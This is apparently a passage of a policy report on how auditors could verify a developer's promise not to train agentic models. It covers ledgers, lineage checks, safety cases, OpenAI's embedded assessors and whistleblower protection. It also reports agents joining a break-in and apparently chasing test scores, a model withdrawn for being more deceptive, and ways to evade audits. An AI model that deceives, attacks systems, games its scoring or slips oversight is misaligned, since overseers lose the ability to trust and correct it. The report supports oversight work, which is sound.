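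Full transcripts of large models cost much more to store. M1 has 456 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 0.9 terabytes. Repeating a stretch of training also requires the optimiser state, the running averages that the training software uses to calculate each update. In a common setup this state adds 12 bytes per parameter, for a total of 6.4 terabytes per checkpoint. At the same price, one checkpoint would cost about $1,500 a year and a hundred would cost about $150,000, more than a quarter of the cost of M1's reinforcement learning run. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the last and best weights of every run above a certain size, and to keep full transcripts for a random selection of runs until the auditor has finished with them.

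The risk of theft may be a more serious problem than the cost of storage. Someone could steal a discarded checkpoint and, as Shavit notes, run it on ordinary consumer hardware. It is also somewhat perverse to require a company that promised not to train agents to keep the ones it trained by mistake. The developer could encrypt the files and store them offline, giving the auditor only the fingerprints. The auditor could test the models in the same jointly trusted data centre as the partial re-runs. The developer could then delete each model after its test, although nobody could compare later products with the deleted weights.

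### Four routes from experiment to product

| Route | What reaches the product | Most useful check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reuse | The experiment's weights | Unbroken training record, or comparison of weights | Long further training can hide the trace |
| Merging | A blend of several models' weights | The same | Published tests do not recover the contributors |
| Distillation | Text written by the experimental model | Record of which model wrote each dataset | Filtering and rewriting the text |
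| Knowledge alone | Researchers' conclusions | None | No weights or text to trace |

Lineage checks should work best against direct reuse. To hide it, the developer would have to invent a path from the declared starting checkpoint to the product that would probably contain either an unexplained jump in the weights or stretches of training that the auditor could not reproduce. If the developer has kept the experimental checkpoint, the auditor can also compare its weights with the product's.

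Without that checkpoint, the auditor might look for traces of suspected agentic tasks in the product itself. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) investigates whether reinforcement learning on particular prompts leaves such a trace. It predicts only a weak trace from prompts the model already handled well, because the model learns little from them.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, as *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) describes. It takes almost no compute, so a developer could add an agent's abilities to a permitted model without running a job large enough to stand out in the ledger. Li and colleagues correctly identified most merged models as descendants of the shared parent but did not try to determine which models had been merged. Ogawa and colleagues excluded merging because a merged model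 has more than one parent.

In a simple case, the auditor could still detect a contribution with the cosine comparison. If an agent made up a quarter of a plain average, and both models had moved equally far from their common parent in unrelated directions, the cosine between the agent's change and the merged model's would be about 0.32, well above the average for siblings. An unbroken training record would help even more, because the merge would show up as a jump that no declared training explains.

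Distillation transfers abilities through text, and comparing weights will not expose it. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count a model distilled from another as independent if the two started from separate random weights. The auditor therefore has to trace the data. Each synthetic dataset could carry the fingerprint of the checkpoint that generated it, and the auditor could calculate how probable the text was under that checkpoint. If the auditor also had the experimental checkpoint, and it consistently gave the text a higher probability than the declared one did, the declared origin would look doubtful. Transcripts full of terminal commands would also be out of place in the training data of a question-answering model, regardless of their source.

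*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to link text to a model's training run. Language models memorize later training examples slightly better than earlier ones, so their output retains a faint trace of the order of the training data. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned models directly. For all but six, the match with the training order was so strong that an unrelated model would show it at most about once in 100 million times.

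When only text was available, the test needed just a few hundred tokens if the testers retrained copies of the suspected source on reshuffled data for the last part of its run, and several hundred thousand if they did not. A synthetic dataset for post-training could easily contain that much. But the test requires an accurate record of the order of the training data. It also could not show which of several models built on the same pretraining run had written the text, because the trace of that run would appear in text from all of them. The developer could also have a permitted model rewrite the agent's transcripts, which would probably weaken the evidence further.

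Lineage checks cannot detect a run if only knowledge carries over from it. Researchers may use an undeclared agentic run to learn which rewards work or how long to train, then delete the weights and rollouts. The promotion rule rightly allows this, since a company cannot declare every idea that came from an experiment. But the knowledge could greatly reduce the compute needed to train a later agent, and the environments and reward code can survive even if every model is deleted. An auditor has to find such a run in the ledger.

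### Models used only inside the company

If a company uses an agent only internally, there is no released product to test. The promotion rule therefore has to count regular internal use as deployment. Otherwise, a company could run an agent for years and call it research.

Testing an experimental model is hard to distinguish from using it, because researchers have to run the model to evaluate it and may keep it running for weeks. A practical rule could require the company to declare the model once people outside the project rely on it for their work, or once it can change the company's code or launch training jobs. This would also avoid disputes over whether code an agent wrote counts as one of its "outputs" when engineers use that code to train another model.

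Shavit points out that the snapshot method could also identify models that are answering requests, because their weights are in the chips' memory too. Inspectors could compare those snapshots with the list of declared models and ask about any that did not match. Snapshots are more likely to catch an agent many employees use every day than one a small team runs occasionally on a few chips. They would miss an agent the company used briefly to generate training data and then deleted.

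## Limits on research runs and the access auditors have

The checks described so far look for an agentic run inside a large and varied research category. The developer and the auditor could also make that category smaller by agreeing that every run needs a stated purpose before it starts, that no experiment may exceed a certain size, that reinforcement learning research gets a fixed allowance, or that someone has to approve each run. Such limits mean little unless an outsider can check them, and in late 2026 outsiders could inspect only selected parts of what AI companies run on their chips.

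### Registering a purpose before the run

Under a registration rule, a team would record a run's purpose, starting checkpoint, planned compute and the result that would end it before launching the run. If the auditor receives a fingerprint of the entry before the run starts, nobody can later rewrite the purpose to fit what happened without the auditor being able to detect the change.

This works well against drift. Suppose the two-day test of a coding environment used 64 chips, so the team registered it for about 3,000 GPU-hours. After a month it would have used 46,000. If the team had to register again once a run exceeded its plan by half, the job would stop at the end of the third day until somebody wrote down a reason to continue. They might well have a good research reason, but they would at least have to consider whether the run was still a test.

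Registration is much weaker against deliberate concealment, because a developer can register a false purpose as easily as it can record one afterwards. It only forces the developer to choose the false purpose early and keep the code and rollouts consistent with it.

OpenAI introduced a similar system, called Control Room, for its own use in November 2026. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that it gives every research job a unique ID. Whenever the job needs a model to generate output, it sends the ID to the software that runs the model, which checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Any research job involving an agent must also be linked to an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is acceptably safe. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

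Reinforcement learning has to go through this checkpoint because every rollout consists of generated text. A researcher who skipped the registration would get no rollouts. OpenAI put the control in the software that runs the models because that software is more uniform than research code, which is decentralised and changes often.

Control Room is meant to stop dangerous jobs within 35 seconds, and OpenAI both issues the IDs and approves the safety cases. A company that wanted to hide a run could set up a separate copy of the software that runs its models. But if the company sent an auditor a fingerprint of each ID and its safety case at the time of issue, the auditor would have a list of declared agentic jobs that the company couldn't edit. At a tool-only developer, that list should be empty or contain only agreed exceptions.

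### A cap on each experiment

A size cap would be simpler to check. The difficulty is choosing one, because useful agents can take less compute than ordinary research.

A cap of 4,000 GPU-hours would narrowly exclude the agentic coding run in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, which took 4,096. It would also stop the larger ablations by Khatri and colleagues after a quarter of their compute, and their longest run after 4 per cent. A cap of 16,000 GPU-hours would allow the ablations, but also an agentic coding run using almost four times as much compute as the published one.

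To prevent splitting, the cap would have to apply to all the compute used since the last declared checkpoint. Otherwise, a team could split a run of M1's size into 17 jobs of no more than 16,000 GPU-hours each. The team could still reset the count by going back to the declared checkpoint and training it on the best rollouts from the earlier jobs, so the count would also have to include the compute used to produce those rollouts.

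### A total allowance

Instead of limiting each experiment, the promise could cap spending on agentic reinforcement learning at a small share of the developer's research budget. MiniMax spent about $109 million outside its final runs, so even a 2 per cent cap would allow about $2.2 million, enough for four runs of M1's size or more than 260 of the agentic coding runs.

A fixed percentage allowance also permits more undeclared training as the company grows. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion outside final runs in 2024. A 2 per cent allowance would be $90 million, enough for roughly 169 runs of M1's size. To rule out even one such run, the allowance would have to be below 0.5 per cent at MiniMax and about 0.01 per cent at OpenAI.

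A fixed sum avoids this and removes any reason to inflate the research budget. At $2 per GPU-hour, $150,000 a year would have paid for the whole project behind *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, including its pilots and failures, but would cover little more than a quarter of M1's run. It would also pay for 18 agentic coding runs, so a developer could still train useful small agents within an allowance sized for a published study.

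An allowance therefore changes the developer's promise from training no agents to training only a few, or only ones that take little compute to train. That may be sensible, but the parties should recognise that it is a compromise.

They also have to decide what counts against the allowance. An allowance that covers all reinforcement learning restricts the question-answering research that the promise permits. If it covers only agentic work, a developer can avoid it by mislabeling jobs, so the auditor again has to check the method behind each one.

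### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for limiting training and research together is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The same draft would separately ban fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

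These thresholds depend on a run's size, so a developer gains nothing by calling a large run an ablation. M1's reinforcement learning used between 5 × 10²² and 2 × 10²³ FLOP, so it would have needed approval. If reinforcement learning counts as fine-tuning, the run would have been illegal at any utilisation above about 11 per cent, and the developer and the inspectors might have disagreed about whether utilisation was above that level.

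The agentic coding run would fall below every threshold. At 20 per cent utilisation, 4,096 H100-hours is about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The draft also requires any group of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, to be in a monitored facility. But if 16 chips each worked as efficiently as the original 256, they could finish the same run in less than 11 days outside a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well as the size of training runs, because training methods keep improving. They cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that needs 10²³ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over two years. The restrictions would cover research into better AI algorithms and into anything that would make the agreement harder to verify.

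Inspectors would check that the developer used only whitelisted methods in approved medium-sized runs. Scher and colleagues would treat a new method as evidence of forbidden research.

A whitelist of training methods may be more useful for the tool-only promise than the thresholds. If the list includes pretraining, training on examples and single-answer reinforcement learning, the developer has to show that each run fits one of them, so the auditor no longer has to prove that a suspicious run was agentic. But researchers could not try a new method until somebody added it to the list. Scher and colleagues want to slow research on new methods, but a tool-only developer has no reason to give up better ways of training question-answering models.

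They intend their proposal to stop superintelligence, and they acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. It would allow safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars, so its limits on agents also differ.

### Safety cases for reinforcement learning

Safety cases come from other industries where failures can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposes applying the idea earlier, by requiring structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear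 power.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the procedure in detail. After a training team writes its safety case, someone from another team looks for flaws and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to verify the safety case. The company would also prepare a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermined the case.

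Only the company's managers have vetoes. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would ideally give the board and ordinary technical staff a veto too, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. For the tool-only promise, the auditor would also need a veto, or at least a copy of the case before the run begins.

Even then, a safety case covers only whether a run is acceptably safe, and a team could write an excellent one for an agent that the company had promised not to train. Its value to the auditor would be in the supporting records. OpenAI wants reviews of the training data and graders, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI also recommends tamper-proof storage of agents' transcripts. An auditor would need much the same material to establish whether a run was agentic.

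The word "frontier" excludes small runs, but the rule for Control Room covers agentic research jobs of any size at OpenAI. The table applies each rule to runs discussed earlier, as if the developer were subject to it.

| Run | MIRI draft | Safety case for frontier reinforcement learning | Control Room's safety-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day test of a coding environment | No approval needed if below 10²² FLOP | Only if the model is at the frontier | Covered |
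| Agentic coding run in *Correctness vs Efficiency* | No approval needed | Probably not covered | Covered |
| A run like M1's, mostly on written problems | Approval needed, and possibly banned | Depends on what counts as frontier | Covered because some tasks were agentic |
| Grok 4's reinforcement learning | Banned | Covered | Covered |
| Large question-answering run on a frontier model | Depends on size | Covered | Covered only if it involves an agent |

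A later OpenAI document, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. This resembles the rule for promoting experiments, although OpenAI's own bodies oversee the review. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes another later document, in which OpenAI proposes that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards at successive capability thresholds, the first of which it has not yet set. Neither arrangement would prevent a company from training a modest agent and keeping it in research.

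### What the limits would cost legitimate research

Approving every run separately would be impractical even at a small laboratory. Kyutai made about 13 runs a day during the nine months it spent on Moshi, counting only those with detailed logs. Fewer than two a day used more than one GPU-month. A reviewer might manage that many, but a company of OpenAI's size would have far more.

Approving whole studies would make more sense than approving each run separately. The 324 runs in the main experiment of *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* could share one approval, provided the researchers listed the settings and planned compute. Without that list, a developer could hide a longer run among the others and claim that the same approval covered it.

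OpenAI's experience after the Hugging Face break-in gives some idea of the burden of stricter controls. Help Net Security reports that moving research to more secure environments took substantial engineering work and caused significant delays. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitors, though OpenAI did not disclose how much of its compute is monitored.

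If generating rollouts takes 50 to 70 per cent of a reinforcement learning run, monitoring at that price would add 10 to 14 per cent to the run's cost. For a run of M1's size, this is about $53,000 to $75,000. A large company could easily afford this, but a university group might have to run fewer experiments. The delays are probably a bigger burden than the compute, especially for researchers who need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

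A strict ban would also prevent some safety research. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines for investigating serious misbehaviour call for targeted ablations or resampling experiments to find out how training produced the misbehaviour, and those ablations would involve training agents. OpenAI also recommends using checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack its own sandboxes and find weaknesses.

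A tool-only developer has less need for this work because it should have no misbehaving agents to investigate. It could study agents that other companies have published, or pay an outside laboratory to train some. Another option is to permit agentic research only on models much weaker than the company's best. But some problems may appear only in strong models. According to Wall Street Journal reporting that thezvi quotes, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more deceptive than its predecessor. A study of a small model might have missed that change.

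If the parties agree on an exemption, the best form may be a short list of approved studies, each with a compute limit and a deadline for deleting the weights. The auditor would then have to judge the purpose of perhaps a dozen studies a year instead of every job in the ledger.

### Protecting research plans

Registration would make the ledger's secrecy problem worse, because it would record a company's ideas before anyone had tested them. A competitor would learn much more from the question "Does partial credit speed up learning?" than from a figure of 48,000 GPU-hours. Scher and colleagues accept that leaking sensitive information is one of the risks of verification.

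Delayed disclosure would reduce this risk. The developer could give the auditor fingerprints immediately and reveal the selected entries six months later, when many of the ideas would be in use or abandoned. The delay would also help the auditor find drift, which early checks miss. But delayed disclosure would be a poor way to stop a dangerous run, so the auditor would need an exception for urgent cases.

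Auditors are also a concern, because they may later work for a competitor or be bought by one. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its new outside assessors, for more than $5 billion. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, include conflict-of-interest disclosures, cooling-off periods and a secure workplace on OpenAI's premises. An auditor of the tool-only promise would need similar rules.

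### What governments and auditors can inspect

The European Commission has the clearest legal powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The documentation must cover training methods, design choices and compute, so it is close to a declared training recipe. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the source code.

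The Commission might obtain records of an experiment that contributed to a model on the European market. But Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service, so an agent kept for research would probably fall outside the Act. The Act also does not forbid agentic training.

Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. How much these reveal about research will depend on what the auditors test. If they check only whether a company follows its published safety framework, they will miss whatever the framework leaves out. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which responds to Californian and European law, applies its risk processes to models the company has deployed externally. It applies them to internal models only in some cases, in connection with the risk of a model circumventing oversight. An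 agent trained in a small experiment would usually not be covered.

In September 2026, OpenAI and five other technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. OpenAI describes its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An auditor could confirm that those controls work without learning the purpose of each training run.

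Much deeper access is possible, as METR showed in August 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI. Its report described about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. METR also examined the agents' reasoning and concluded that they seemed mainly interested in how their test was scored. With such evidence, an auditor could easily tell an agentic run from question answering.

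But the investigators already knew which incident to examine, and Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly. An auditor checking a tool-only promise would first have to find the run.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research (which studies deception by AI systems) and Transluce (which builds tools for examining models). OpenAI's terms, as quoted by thezvi, include access to checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and staff, depending on what each assessment needs.

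METR's access comes closest to what an audit of the tool-only promise would require. METR can sample checkpoints, training rollouts and monitoring records, and can set its own priorities within the agreed scope. But the first phase covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. That run is among the least informative for an auditor looking for misclassified research, because nobody would mistake it for a small ablation.

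The other three have different tasks:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. It can see selected checkpoints, training data and records of interventions in training.
- Goodfire will analyse the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of alignment after post-training, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.

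These assessments include access to internal run records, but only for selected runs and questions. None is meant to reconcile a complete list of runs with the chip-hours, or to check whether the label "research" is accurate. According to thezvi, none addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. In the text that HeadTopics reposted, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Starting with a pilot is reasonable, and four capable groups inside a frontier company will probably learn things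 no outsider could have learned a year earlier. But for checking the tool-only promise, a plain list of every research job would be more useful than deeper access to the largest one.

A court may eventually obtain more information than auditors can, because lawyers can usually demand internal documents relevant to a case. ITPro reports, for example, that California has sued OpenAI over what the state calls a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. But a lawsuit comes too late for routine checking.

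### Interviews as evidence of purpose

Ledgers, power readings and model weights can show what a job did, but an auditor usually has to ask the people involved why they ran it and when they began to treat it as more than an experiment. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective, citing strong precedents and the many kinds of claim such programmes can verify.

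Suppose the auditor is asking about the coding-reward ablations. The researcher who launched them can explain what she hoped to learn and when she had her answer. The engineer who maintained the environments can say whether the model had a terminal, and the product team can say whether anyone asked for the checkpoint. If, in separate interviews, the researcher says the experiment ended in March and the product team says it was waiting for an improved checkpoint in April, the auditor can check whether training continued after the experiment ended.

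Interviews are less reliable at detecting deliberate concealment than drift, but interviewing more people helps. If 15 people knew the truth about a run, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of revealing it when asked, interviewing all 15 would give a 79 per cent chance that at least one did. Interviewing three would give 27 per cent. In practice, colleagues may influence one another and share fears about their jobs, which would lower both figures.

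Who chooses the interviewees therefore matters. According to HeadTopics' text of the NPR report, Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, even if the employee approaches Apollo first. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. A company may need such a rule to protect confidential information, but an employee who wanted to report a mislabelled run would first have to become known to the employer.

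According to Apollo Research's announcement, quoted by thezvi, Apollo also cannot publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but a run's purpose may be recorded only in people's memories and private messages. An auditor who heard from five people that an "ablation" had become a product might therefore be unable to report it.

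Written instructions to AI systems may help fill this gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's coding agents succeed on their own in 35 per cent of tasks that involve launching training runs and 79 per cent of those that involve monitoring them. As these rates rise, fewer people may know the details of any given run, which would make interviews less informative. But a researcher who asks an agent to launch a run has to tell it what to do and often why. If the company keeps those instructions, the auditor can often get a statement of the run's purpose that was written before the run began, to direct the agent rather than to satisfy an audit.

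### Protection for whistleblowers

Auditors can interview only the people they know to ask, so employees also need a safe way to come forward. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict. Such a small pool makes interviews and whistleblower programmes manageable, but an employer may also easily guess who spoke.

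Existing law may not protect someone who reports a breach of a tool-only promise. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the public or a violation of the act. A mislabelled agentic experiment might be neither, because most small agents are not catastrophically dangerous and the promise is a private commitment. The agreement between the developer and the auditor should therefore include its own protections. It could release employees from confidentiality when they speak to the auditor about training runs, forbid retaliation, and let the auditor investigate without naming the source.

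According to thezvi, OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. All three have criticised the restrictions on the embedded assessors. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees might reasonably hesitate to tell an assessor that a run's label is wrong.
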